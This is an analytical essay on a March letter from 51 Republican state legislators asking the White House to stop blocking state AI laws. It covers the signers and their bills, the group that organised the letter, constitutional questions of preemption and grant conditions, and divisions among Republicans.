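The signers had good reason to prefer the January order to the December one. In January, Trump declared a policy of sustaining America's dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The December order kept the part about dominance almost word for word but replaced those three purposes with "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". A legislator can much more easily argue that a child-safety law promotes human flourishing than that a state law promotes a single national framework.

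"Human flourishing" had also become a slogan for conservatives who wanted a different executive order. Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that rival drafts were circulating, some with input from AI and family groups on the right. One draft put "human flourishing" first and defined it to include "family health" and middle-class prosperity. The White House called any discussion of executive orders speculation. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, publicly called for an order "focused on human flourishing", KSL reported, and state representative Paul Cutler, who later signed the March letter, agreed with him. By using the phrase, the signers reminded Trump of his own words. They may also have wanted to show other conservatives where they stood, though that is a guess.

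The law firm Mintz instead read the letter as a response to the December order's exception for child safety. As evidence, it quoted the signers' sentence about state legislation on "transparency, youth safeguards, and other AI risks".

The letter does not support this reading very well. The sentence doesn't mention any order, and transparency is not one of the exceptions. Trump had singled out disclosure laws for scrutiny in the December order, so legislators relying on its exceptions were unlikely to put transparency first. Two of their concerns, young people and data centres, do match subjects that Trump had excepted, but voters were also complaining about both.

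Other critics did make the argument that Mintz attributed to the letter. Six days earlier, an article in the Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of having "abruptly reneged on its compromise" with Republican state lawmakers by opposing a child-safety bill. In the Daily Signal story that the signers footnoted, a White House official defended the administration by quoting the December order's line about protecting children as evidence that it supported such rules. Mintz was right that the exception was part of the dispute, but the signers did not base their argument on it. They may have seen that the argument would be weak because the exception covers so little.

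### Why blame "officials"?

The signers blamed officials for a policy that was Trump's own. Three days before he signed the December order, Trump wrote on Truth Social that "There must be only One Rulebook" for AI, as LexisNexis (2025) reported. The New York Post headline in the letter's first footnote begins "Trump opposes AI safety bill in Utah". The signers did have a literal basis for blaming officials, because the White House memo against HB 286 came from an office and has no person's name on it.

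The signers attributed goals to the president and pressure to officials. They did not name Sacks, and their sharpest accusation was about "recent attempts", without identifying who made them.

This wording would have let Trump change course without admitting a mistake, because he could have told his staff to stop and presented this as following his January order. It also gave the signers some protection, since a legislator who criticises unnamed officials is harder to accuse of disloyalty than one who criticises the president. Axios reported the same week that fear of angering the White House was holding back Republicans who wanted AI safety laws. Both purposes are inferred from the letter's text and the circumstances.

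Some Republicans may also have believed that the staff were the problem. In April, one state legislator complained to Axios about "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be". The legislator still blamed the staff despite speaking anonymously, and so having less need to be tactful about Trump. Fiefia, by contrast, had criticised the December order under his own name, calling it "an overreaching act" that disregarded the Tenth Amendment. That amendment reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution does not give the federal government.

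A letter in Fiefia's terms would have been clearer but would probably have attracted fewer Republican signers. The softer version made it easy for Trump to say that he valued the states as partners and wanted children protected, without giving up any part of the December order.

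## Who signed the letter, and who organised it?

Fifty-one legislators from 22 states signed the March letter. Ten were state senators, and the other 41 sat in lower chambers. About a quarter of the signers came from Ohio.

| States | Signers from each | Total | Senators in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 13 | 13 | 1 |
| New Hampshire | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Iowa, North Dakota | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Kansas | 3 | 3 | 1 |
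| Arizona, Kentucky, South Carolina, Tennessee, Utah | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Alabama, Arkansas, Georgia, Idaho, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, Montana, New Jersey, Oregon, South Dakota, West Virginia | 1 | 12 | 2 |

These figures come from the list of names that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published with the letter. News accounts gave different totals, but only Axios' was wrong. It reported 50 signers, one too few, probably because its reporter was rounding. Nexstar Media and Mintz both wrote "more than 50", and Mintz correctly gave the number of states as 22. ARI's press release, by Rocco, had "50+" in the headline and "51 state legislators from more than a dozen states" in the text, which was accurate but made the number of states sound smaller than it was.

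Only two Utah legislators signed, Senator Heidi Balderree and Representative Paul Cutler. Utah's HB 286 and Florida's AI Bill of Rights had provoked the dispute. Doug Fiefia, who sponsored HB 286, did not sign, although he signed the June letter to Congress. Michael McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, did not sign either. Tom Leek, who sponsored the Florida bill, did not sign, nor did any other Florida legislator.

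A name can be missing because someone refused to sign, overlooked an email or never received one, so the absences are poor evidence of what these people thought. Fiefia, for example, had already attacked the December order under his own name, so his absence is not evidence that he supported the White House.

### The signers and their AI bills

Louis Blessing, an Ohio state senator from Colerain Township, near Cincinnati, seems to have been the lead signer. His name comes first in a list that is otherwise ordered alphabetically by state, from Alabama to West Virginia. In April 2025 he and another Republican, Terry Johnson, introduced SB 163, which would criminalise making, sending or possessing AI-generated sexual images of children.

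The bill would also require AI systems to watermark the images and videos they generate, according to the Ohio Senate's *Senate Passes Blessing, Johnson Bill* (2026). If someone removed a watermark to hide where an image came from and another person complained, the attorney general would have six months to investigate. After that, the complainant could go to court. Providers would also have to attach provenance data, a record of the content's origin, according to *S.B. 163 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson and Keller, 2026).

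The White House is unlikely to object to the criminal provisions of SB 163, since Trump signed a federal law against sexual deepfakes. The administration's complaint about fifty different sets of rules applies more to the bill's watermark provisions.

Ohio's Senate passed the bill on May 20, 2026, and the House sent it to its Technology and Innovation Committee a week later, according to the Ohio House's *Senate Bill 163* (2025). Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* identifies the committee's chairman as Thad Claggett, who also signed the March letter.

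Claggett's own bill, HB 469, would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them legal personhood. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* that an AI system could not marry, own property or hold a leadership position in a company. Claggett's larger aim was to stop people from escaping liability by blaming their software. He told Evans (2025), in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*, that "the human is responsible before the court". Under his bill, the user or developer would be liable for any harm an AI tool caused, and developers would have to prioritise safety in their designs.

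TechNet, the trade association that also opposed HB 286 in Utah, said these liability rules posed "an existential risk" to developers. It also complained that the bill's definition of AI could cover almost any software. Cory Scott, who runs a cybersecurity and privacy centre at Cleveland State University, thought the bill was commendable but agreed about the definition, which he said would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. Claggett promised to narrow the definition.

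Claggett was still overhauling the bill when the letter went out. He told Axios that he knew how hard it was for Congress to deal with "leading-edge stuff" and that this was "okay", but that Ohio would keep working because "we are very interested in protecting our people". The Ohio House's *House Bill 469* shows that the bill had not left committee by April.

Some signers were defending more than light disclosure rules. Claggett's HB 469 would make AI developers liable in court for harm, while HB 286, the Utah bill that the White House called unfixable, dealt mainly with plans and reports. HB 469 also has no revenue threshold like Utah's, at least in the version that Strohacker and Evans describe.

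Georgia state representative Todd Jones accepted much of the administration's argument. "We shouldn't have a patchwork of 50 different rules", he said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia lawmakers eye AI laws amid warnings from the White House* (2026), but he did not expect Congress to act as fast as he would like. He was defending SB 540, a bill that would make companion chatbots remind adults every three hours, and minors every hour, that the chatbot is not human.

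Georgia's legislature sent SB 540, which would take effect in summer 2027, to Governor Brian Kemp in March. Jones said the delay gave Washington "about a year and three months to get it right". Another Georgia Republican, Kay Kirkpatrick, called the Trump administration to ask whether it objected to her bill requiring a human to decide on denials of medical coverage. She did not sign the March letter, but her call was an example of the partnership the signers asked for. The drawback is that it lets federal officials vet a state bill.

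Jones and Brad Thomas, another Republican, had previously introduced one bill to make election interference with AI a felony and another to audit state agencies' use of AI, according to the Georgia House of Representatives' *Reps. Brad Thomas and Todd Jones Introduce Legislation on Artificial Intelligence*.

Balderree, the Utah senator, represents much of Silicon Slopes, the state's technology corridor. She opposed the moratorium in June 2025, telling reporters she was "baffled how this even made it into" Trump's tax and spending bill, KSL reported. She called federal interference with the states "a constitutional issue" and "not simply a nuisance" in Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*.

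Cutler, the other Utah signer, was chief sponsor of a 2026 bill to revise the rules for the state's AI policy office and its "learning laboratory", through which the office studies AI with companies. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) shows that the bill's Senate sponsor was Kirk Cullimore, the majority leader, who had doubts about HB 286. Cutler was evidently able to work with HB 286's most powerful sceptic in the Senate and still object to White House pressure.

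Other signers had less to do with AI. Scott Stadthagen sat on the Alabama House's committees on state government and fiscal responsibility. The Alabama Legislature lists no AI bills among those he sponsored between 2024 and 2026, which dealt with subjects such as foreign ownership of land, labour unions and pension investments in Chinese military companies.

Bud Hulsey has represented the Kingsport area in the Tennessee House since 2015. On April 16, soon after he signed the letter, the House voted 94–0 for an "Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act", and 15 of the bill's 16 sponsors were Republicans, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). The title names the same two concerns as HB 286. The unanimous vote suggests that a Tennessee Republican took no great political risk at home by favouring AI rules, though it is weak evidence of any one member's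 views.

### The group behind the letter

The letter does not mention ARI, and neither do the articles by Axios, Nexstar Media and Mintz. MLex, a news service that covers regulation, named the group in *US state Republican lawmakers urge White House not to block AI laws* (2026), but readers of the other accounts could easily have assumed that the 51 Republicans had come together on their own.

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023. Carson is its president, and Gastfriend is its executive director. Gastfriend previously ran a digital health company, according to ARI's *Eric Gastfriend*. ARI describes itself as bipartisan and works on current harms from AI, national security and emerging risks. It is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than an ordinary charity. It also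 has a political action committee, a fund for spending on elections, which files reports with the federal election regulator, such as ARI PAC's *FEC Form 3X*.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) takes no money from for-profit corporations or from outside the United States, and says it runs independently of its donors. ARI's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and Coefficient Giving among the group's supporters. Both founders have also given money. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large grant-maker that recommended $3 million for ARI over two years. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* lists the grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI.

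ARI therefore does not depend on the companies it wants governments to regulate. But at least one of its major funders supports it because of a particular worry about AI. People who think that worry is exaggerated may discount the letter, though the funding is irrelevant to whether the signers meant what they signed.

### The letters of 2025

ARI had gathered state legislators' signatures at least twice before, both times for bipartisan letters to Congress. In June 2025, 260 legislators from all 50 states asked Congress to drop the moratorium. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, according to ARI's MacKenzie in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption*. Brandon Guffey, a Republican representative from South Carolina, led the effort with Liz Larson, the Democratic leader in South Dakota's Senate.

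ARI shared the organising that time with Common Sense, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the Transparency Coalition and Encode, according to *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. Encode was one of the two groups that later commissioned the Utah poll on HB 286.

The second letter, dated November 24, 2025, opposed adding preemption to the annual defence bill. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, published by ARI, gives 290 signers in its headline, but its party breakdown adds up to 280: 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states. The lower figure is almost certainly right, and MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025) also gives it.

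The March letter had about half as many Republican signers as the November one. The drop is hard to interpret because ARI was asking for something different. In 2025 a Republican could join a large bipartisan group writing to Congress about a provision that many Republicans disliked. The March signers, without any Democrats, were telling a president of their own party that his staff should stop pressing states over AI bills. Guffey, the lead Republican in June 2025, did not sign in March, though two of his South Carolina colleagues did.

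ARI's Carson said in June 2025 that there was "room for a debate" on preempting a targeted set of state laws as part of a federal framework. He objected to the moratorium because it was too broad and Congress was offering nothing in return. The March signers' offer to help shape a national framework fits that position.

### Did ARI manufacture the protest?

Letters of this kind can make support look more spontaneous than it was. An advocacy group drafts a text, approaches legislators who seem likely to agree, and publishes the names of those who sign. ARI's release did not give the number of legislators it had approached, so the public can't tell how many declined or ignored the request. Signing also takes little effort. The concentration of signatures in Ohio might reflect strong feeling there, but it could just as easily mean that Blessing or a colleague asked others to sign.

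ARI probably helped write the March letter as well. Blessing co-led the June letter with Senator Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, whose office described it in *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) as "organized and written in partnership with" ARI. The text of the June letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) closely resembles the March one. Both have a paragraph about worried parents, consumers, and communities upset by data centres, then call the states "laboratories of democracy" and warn against attempts to "freeze" their work.

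The phrase about laboratories is a cliché that legislators use unprompted, and it appeared in both 2025 letters. Blessing could also have reused language from one letter in the other. Still, a shared template would explain why the March signers' list of concerns fitted HB 286 so badly.

The signers could still have been sincere. Politicians often sign text that someone else drafted, and these 51 publicly objected to their own president's policy while Axios was reporting that other Republicans feared angering the White House. The other side had organisers too. Pluribus News reported that the technology industry, venture capitalists and free-market think tanks broadly supported a pause on state laws during the fight over the moratorium.

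Some signers had taken the same position earlier. Balderree and Blessing spoke against the moratorium at a press conference in June 2025, along with Fiefia and five other Republicans, according to MacKenzie's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*. ARI also hosted that event, so it may be weaker evidence than it first appears.

Better evidence comes from people who acted without ARI's name attached. In May 2025 the National Conference of State Legislatures, the legislatures' own association, wrote to a US House committee to oppose the moratorium, calling it "a significant overreach into states’ authority" (NCSL, 2025). Fiefia told FOX 13 that he wrote the Utah legislators' letter against the moratorium himself, and the Republican leaders of the Utah House were among those who sent it. Blessing introduced SB 163 before the US House put the moratorium into its budget bill. Claggett's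 bill was before the Ohio House by October 2025, two months before Trump signed the December order.

These legislators already believed that states should regulate AI. ARI gave them a common text, an occasion to send it and some publicity. There is much less evidence about the motives of a signer such as Stadthagen, who had sponsored no AI bill in the previous three sessions. His signature could reflect a settled view about AI, a general dislike of federal interference or a favour to a colleague.

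## Does the letter's states' rights argument hold?

The signers made their states' rights argument in one short paragraph of the March letter. Broken into steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. States may pass laws against the harms that AI does to their residents.
2. In doing so they act as "laboratories of democracy".
3. Federal efforts to "freeze" state lawmaking, or to discourage states from passing laws, risk infringing on states' rights.
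4. The White House should therefore stop trying to block state AI laws.

The argument's starting point is sound. States have a general power, called the police power, to protect their residents' health, safety and economic well-being. They have often used it to regulate new technologies before Congress did, according to *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a Harvard Law Review essay critical of the December order. The federal government has no such general power, only the powers the Constitution lists.

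The claim about infringement is much harder to assess because "discourage" covers actions that the Constitution treats very differently. To discourage states from regulating AI, an official can criticise a bill, the Justice Department can sue over a law, an agency can withhold a grant, and Congress can pass a statute.

### Where the "laboratories" idea comes from

The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required a licence to sell ice, ruling that it violated the constitutional guarantee of due process. Brandeis wrote that "a single courageous State may, if its citizens choose, serve as a laboratory".

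Brandeis accepted that the Court had the power to stop Oklahoma's experiment, but he urged his fellow justices to be careful about using it. He wanted the power to experiment to exist "in the States and the Nation", and he did not argue that a president must keep quiet about a state's plans or that Congress may not override them. The Court never overruled the majority's decision, but the Center for the Study of Federalism considers it effectively superseded by later rulings that gave legislatures broad authority. The signers could fairly cite Brandeis's idea as a reason to let states experiment, but it gives them no legal right against the White House.

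Brandeis also wrote that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country". That is less obviously true of a law about an AI model that people use in every state than of one about an ice plant in Oklahoma City that sold to people nearby.

### Stating opposition to a bill

The White House memo against HB 286 was a statement of opinion, and federal officials are free to express opinions about state bills. They can't give a legislature orders, because a rule against "commandeering" bars the federal government from compelling states to govern on its behalf.

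The Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) traces the anti-commandeering rule through three Supreme Court decisions. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Court struck down a law that made states either take ownership of radioactive waste or regulate it as Congress instructed. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it struck down a requirement that state law enforcement officers run background checks on handgun buyers. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it struck down a federal law that barred most states from authorising sports betting. Justice Samuel Alito compared that law to stationing federal officers in state legislatures and letting them stop votes.

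The memo, which did the most to prompt the letter, carried no such authority, so the White House was within its constitutional rights to send it.

Persuasion backed by a threat would be a harder case. If an official had told Utah's legislators that the state would lose its broadband money for passing HB 286, the pressure would also have raised the question of whether the administration could lawfully withhold that money. There is no public evidence that anyone made such a threat.

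### Suing over an enacted law

The signers would have been right to reject any claim that the December order itself cancelled state laws. The order "does not, and could not" do that, according to *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis for LawAI. States evidently understood this. ABC News reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) that they were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order.

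The administration needs a court order to stop a state from enforcing a law. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that setting up the task force changed no company's legal duties, because the Justice Department still has to sue and a judge has to grant an injunction. Asking a court for an injunction doesn't in itself infringe a state's rights, and if the judge finds the law unconstitutional, the state never had a right to enforce it.

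The main limit on the task force is the strength of its legal arguments. According to LAist, David Sacks suggested on X that the federal government could override state AI laws under its power to regulate interstate commerce. But the Constitution gives that power to Congress. When Congress has not acted, the government has to rely on the "dormant" commerce clause, which courts have inferred from Congress's power and use to strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily.

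The Supreme Court made such cases difficult to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It rejected pork producers' challenge to a California animal welfare law that affected how farmers in other states raised pigs. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion treated deliberate favouritism towards a state's own businesses as the main thing the doctrine forbids. Bullock therefore expects the best-known state AI laws to survive, since they don't favour local developers. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, a conservative commentary in The Daily Signal, makes the same point. HB 286 would have been in a similar position, because its duties depended on a company's revenue and computing power, not on where it had its offices.

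Supporters of lawsuits against state AI laws prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down an Arizona rule that growers had to pack their cantaloupes in the state. The Court held that even a law that treats everyone alike is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen Horowitz applied this test to AI in September 2025, arguing that bills such as New York's RAISE Act, which covers frontier models, were unlikely to make people much safer.

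Bullock replies that this is a policy disagreement, which judges usually leave to legislatures, and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished Arizona's rule from safety laws. The reply is persuasive, but judges have some room to disagree because the test requires them to weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

When the Justice Department first went to court over a state AI law, it used a different argument, based on equal protection. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado over its law against algorithmic discrimination. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six claims, including one under the Commerce Clause. The department joined the case on April 24. It alleged that Colorado was forcing developers to discriminate, while also allowing them to discriminate to promote diversity, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*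 by Cooper, Weaver and colleagues. That argument would have been little use against HB 286, which was about safety plans and reports.

No judge decided whether it was right. A magistrate judge paused enforcement after xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked to suspend the case's deadlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Colorado then replaced the law with a narrower one before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry. A lawsuit can evidently add to the pressure on a state without a ruling, though Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, already wanted to get rid of the law.

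The department had less success in Minnesota, which had banned AI tools that generate realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement in August supporting xAI's challenge to the ban. The judge refused to block the law on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI, which had argued that the ban violated free speech, appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Neither case has tested whether a patchwork of state AI laws is itself unconstitutional.

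### Attaching conditions to grants

The signers' best legal argument would have been about federal funding, which they did not mention. Congress controls federal spending, so agencies can impose only the conditions that Congress has authorised, and a president can't add others by executive order. A condition must also relate to the purpose of the grant and be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to.

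Congress wrote a formula for dividing the funding in the broadband programme, BEAD, among the states, and nothing in the statute seems to let officials withhold a state's share for unrelated reasons. In the December order, Trump tried to connect AI regulation to the programme by asserting that fragmented AI laws threaten the networks BEAD pays for. Bullock finds this "hard to take seriously", and it is difficult to see how a rule about an AI company's disclosures would prevent the laying of cable. Ted Cruz's 2025 proposal had a stronger legal basis because Congress itself would have set the condition, and it would have bound only the states that took new money.

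States recently won a similar case against the Transportation Department, which had told grant recipients that they must help enforce federal immigration law. In November 2025, a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant laws, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on conditional spending. A higher court could still reverse that decision.

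A state suing over BEAD would face extra obstacles. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions. In suits under the BEAD statute, courts can overturn a decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. A state might avoid that restriction by arguing that officials acted entirely outside the statute, but courts seldom accept this argument. Bullock still gives the states "at least a decent chance".

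The December order also covers other discretionary grants, which make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year. For some of these, Congress may have left agencies free to refuse a state for almost any reason. A court would have to decide whether such conditions are lawful for each grant programme separately.

A threat to withhold broadband money can influence states even if it would fail in court. Virginia legislators held back on AI bills in 2026 partly because of this money, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), although the Commerce Department had missed its deadline for naming "onerous" laws. During the 2025 fight in Congress, the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry warned that small conservative states with many rural residents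 need the money, while California and New York can afford to do without it. If they are right, the grant conditions put the most pressure on states like those many of the signers represent.

### Passing a preemptive statute

The signers were wrong if they meant that states have a right to keep their AI laws whatever Congress decides. Congress can override those laws under its power to regulate interstate commerce and the Constitution's Supremacy Clause. Even DeSantis, who was promoting Florida's AI Bill of Rights, accepted in December 2025 that Congress can preempt the states "on certain issues", according to The Capitolist's *Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's order, DeSantis says*.

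Congress can preempt state law only by regulating private people or companies. The sports betting law failed in *Murphy* because it was "a direct command to the States", in the majority's words as quoted by SCOTUSblog.

This might matter for a draft bill that two House members, one from each party, released in June 2026. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from crafting or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The duties on developers are ordinary regulation of companies, but a ban on crafting laws, taken literally, looks more like the command that the Court rejected in *Murphy*.

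Careful drafting could probably solve the problem. In *Murphy*, Alito approved of a 1978 law that stops states from regulating airline fares, because its real effect is to give airlines the freedom to set their own. Congress could likewise give AI developers a right to operate free of certain state rules. The 2025 moratorium would probably have needed a defence like this, since it barred states from enforcing certain rules and put no duties on AI companies.

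Federal agencies can also preempt state laws, but only with authority from Congress. In the December order, Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider an AI disclosure standard that would preempt state laws. The commission regulates telecommunications services, but AI is not a telecommunications service. Lawrence Spiwak, a legal scholar who strongly supports preemption, called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

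The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about presidents acting alone, but its claim about agencies is a little too broad, because Congress could give an agency that power.

### Should the White House have held back anyway?

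The signers also made the political claim that federalism is a principle "conservatives have long defended". Someone can believe that Washington should leave states alone even where the law lets it interfere, and so consider the memo against HB 286 lawful but wrong. No court decision about commandeering or commerce can refute that belief.

Neither Utah's legislature nor Florida's had passed its bill, so it is less clear what respecting the states' choices would have meant. The signers could reply that legislators should decide without pressure from Washington. But companies, campaigners and governors pressure legislators all the time, and a president whom many of their voters supported has some claim to be heard too.

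A policy of leaving states alone also works best when each state's choices mainly affect its own residents. The administration's case is strongest here, because a company trains a frontier model once and releases it across the country, so one state's rules on testing can affect people everywhere. *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the attorney general's memo creating the Department of Justice task force, repeats Trump's warning about a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes."

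HB 286 would have applied to more than products sold in Utah, because its reporting duties also covered models that companies used only internally, presumably often in other states. The bill also resembled California's law. If one state after another passes a similar bill, California's legislators will have written something close to a national rule without a vote in Congress.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that companies can now detect where users are and switch features on or off by state. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not then tell which of their readers were in New York. The Supreme Court took account of how much the internet had changed when it upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), though that was a free speech case.

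This is a good answer for Florida's AI Bill of Rights, since a company could show its chatbot reminders only to Florida users. But it doesn't work well for the catastrophic-risk half of HB 286, because a developer can't test a model for biological weapons risk only in Utah.

But HB 286 would not have made developers build a separate model for Utah either. Bullock describes California's law as requiring the kind of safety protocols that every frontier developer already writes and publishes. HB 286's resemblance to that law helps the states' case, because a second similar law adds much less work for developers than a conflicting one. The signers also offered to work on "consistency," which could have helped with any remaining differences.

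The similarity of the state laws doesn't settle who should regulate AI, and some officials may have disliked the laws' content as much as their number. A draft of the December order, leaked in November, criticised California's law by name and dismissed a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. Trump left both passages out of the version he signed.

The signers' side has a better argument about who should decide, because Congress could have set a national standard and had not done so by March 2026. Courts don't treat congressional inaction as a ban on state laws, and they have often required a clear statement from Congress before letting an agency displace those laws. The problem was no closer to a solution that October, when the chief judge of the federal court in northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave judges to work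 out how to regulate AI, according to Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI*.

Leaving AI companies mostly unregulated may be a reasonable national policy, as the administration could argue, but Congress had not voted for it, and the Senate had removed the moratorium that would have imposed it on the states. When the White House told Utah to drop HB 286, there was no federal law on frontier models to take the bill's place.

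## What did the letter show about Republican divisions on AI regulation?

Nearly every Republican in this dispute wanted a federal AI law eventually. Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had helped stop, said he supported a federal standard, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026). But he said that "silencing states is not the answer".

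Republicans disagreed about whether states should pass AI laws before Congress did or wait. Among those who wanted state laws, some would have covered developers of frontier models, and others only chatbots and child safety. Republicans also disagreed about whether the White House should intervene in legislatures their party runs.

The March letter took a side on all three questions, which makes the party look more neatly split than it was. Many prominent Republicans had a clear view on one question but a vague or different one on another.

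| Republican | Should states act before Congress does? | Should rules cover frontier developers? | View of White House pressure on legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Mostly no | Not through differing state laws | Helped lead the campaign against state laws |
| Ted Cruz, US senator | No | Wanted to pause state rules | Unclear |
| Daniel Perez, Florida House speaker | No, unless Congress fails to act | Left it to Washington | Sympathetic |
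| Mike Schultz, Utah House speaker | Yes | Doubtful, preferred the chatbot bill | Sympathetic |
| Marsha Blackburn, US senator | Yes in 2025, then turned to a federal bill | Emphasis on children and consumers | Unclear |
| Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee attorney general | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Josh Hawley, US senator | Yes | Emphasis on children | Unclear |
| Ron DeSantis, Florida governor | Yes | Emphasis on children and consumers | Critical |
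| Spencer Cox, Utah governor | Yes | Yes by September 2026, through Congress | Critical |
| The 51 signers | Yes | Yes, along with child safety | Opposed |

### Should states act before Congress does?

Republicans had split openly over state AI regulation eight months before the March letter. On June 27, 2025, a group of 17 Republican governors (2025), including Cox of Utah, Sarah Sanders of Arkansas and Brian Kemp of Georgia, asked congressional leaders to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it four days later.

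The governors sounded a lot like the March signers. They praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance", called the states "laboratories of democracy" and asked for only one change. They objected that the moratorium would suspend state protections for ten years while everyone waited for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress".

There were 27 Republican governors that summer, according to NCSL's *2025 State & Legislative Partisan Composition* (2025), so most of them signed. They took less of a risk than the March signers, though. They wrote to Congress about a provision in a bill and did not criticise the White House. The laws they defended covered things like sexual images of real people and telling users when they were dealing with AI. None of their examples put duties on frontier developers.

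Sacks, on the other side, denied that he wanted to eliminate every state law. Beecher Local's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails* (2025) quotes him as saying of the December order, "The focus is on excessive and onerous State laws". He had also written on X that preemption "would not apply to generally applicable state laws", which The Daily Signal took as a sign that the administration would leave existing child-safety laws alone.

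Sacks's exception for generally applicable laws would not have protected the Utah and Florida bills, because they were aimed specifically at AI. A generally applicable law is one that doesn't single out AI, such as a rule that every online platform must protect children from predators.

Cruz had tried to limit state AI regulation through Congress. Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026) lists him among the moratorium's leading Senate supporters. He joined the 99–1 vote to strike his own provision, but that is not evidence that he had changed his mind.

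Perez, the speaker who kept Florida's AI Bill of Rights off the House floor, shifted his position slightly during 2026. In February he told reporters that the federal government had "first dibs" on AI. In April he said that nothing in Trump's order or the proposed federal legislation told states to "have 50 different proposals on artificial intelligence", WLRN (2026) reported. But on April 28 he added that if Congress failed to act, "ultimately the state's got to do what we have to do".

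Perez gave Congress no deadline and suggested that his successor, Sam Garrison, would take up the issue, according to the Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom*. But he had conceded that a state may act if Washington doesn't, so he and DeSantis disagreed mainly about how long to wait.

DeSantis was unwilling to wait. "I oppose stripping Florida of our ability to legislate", he wrote when he launched his AI proposal (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*). In June 2026, responding to reports that the White House and its allies in Congress were trying to revive preemption, he wrote that overriding the states without a "sensible federal framework" would be "just an amnesty for Big Tech" (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws*, 2026). So he too could accept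 preemption if Congress replaced state laws with an adequate federal framework.

Florida's fight was partly about things other than AI. DeSantis and Perez had long been feuding, and Perez refused to take up both AI and the governor's vaccine proposals on the same day. The Washington Examiner noted that people had floated DeSantis as a 2028 presidential candidate. A Florida House member who voted with Perez, or a senator who voted with DeSantis, may have been choosing between two politicians as much as between two AI policies.

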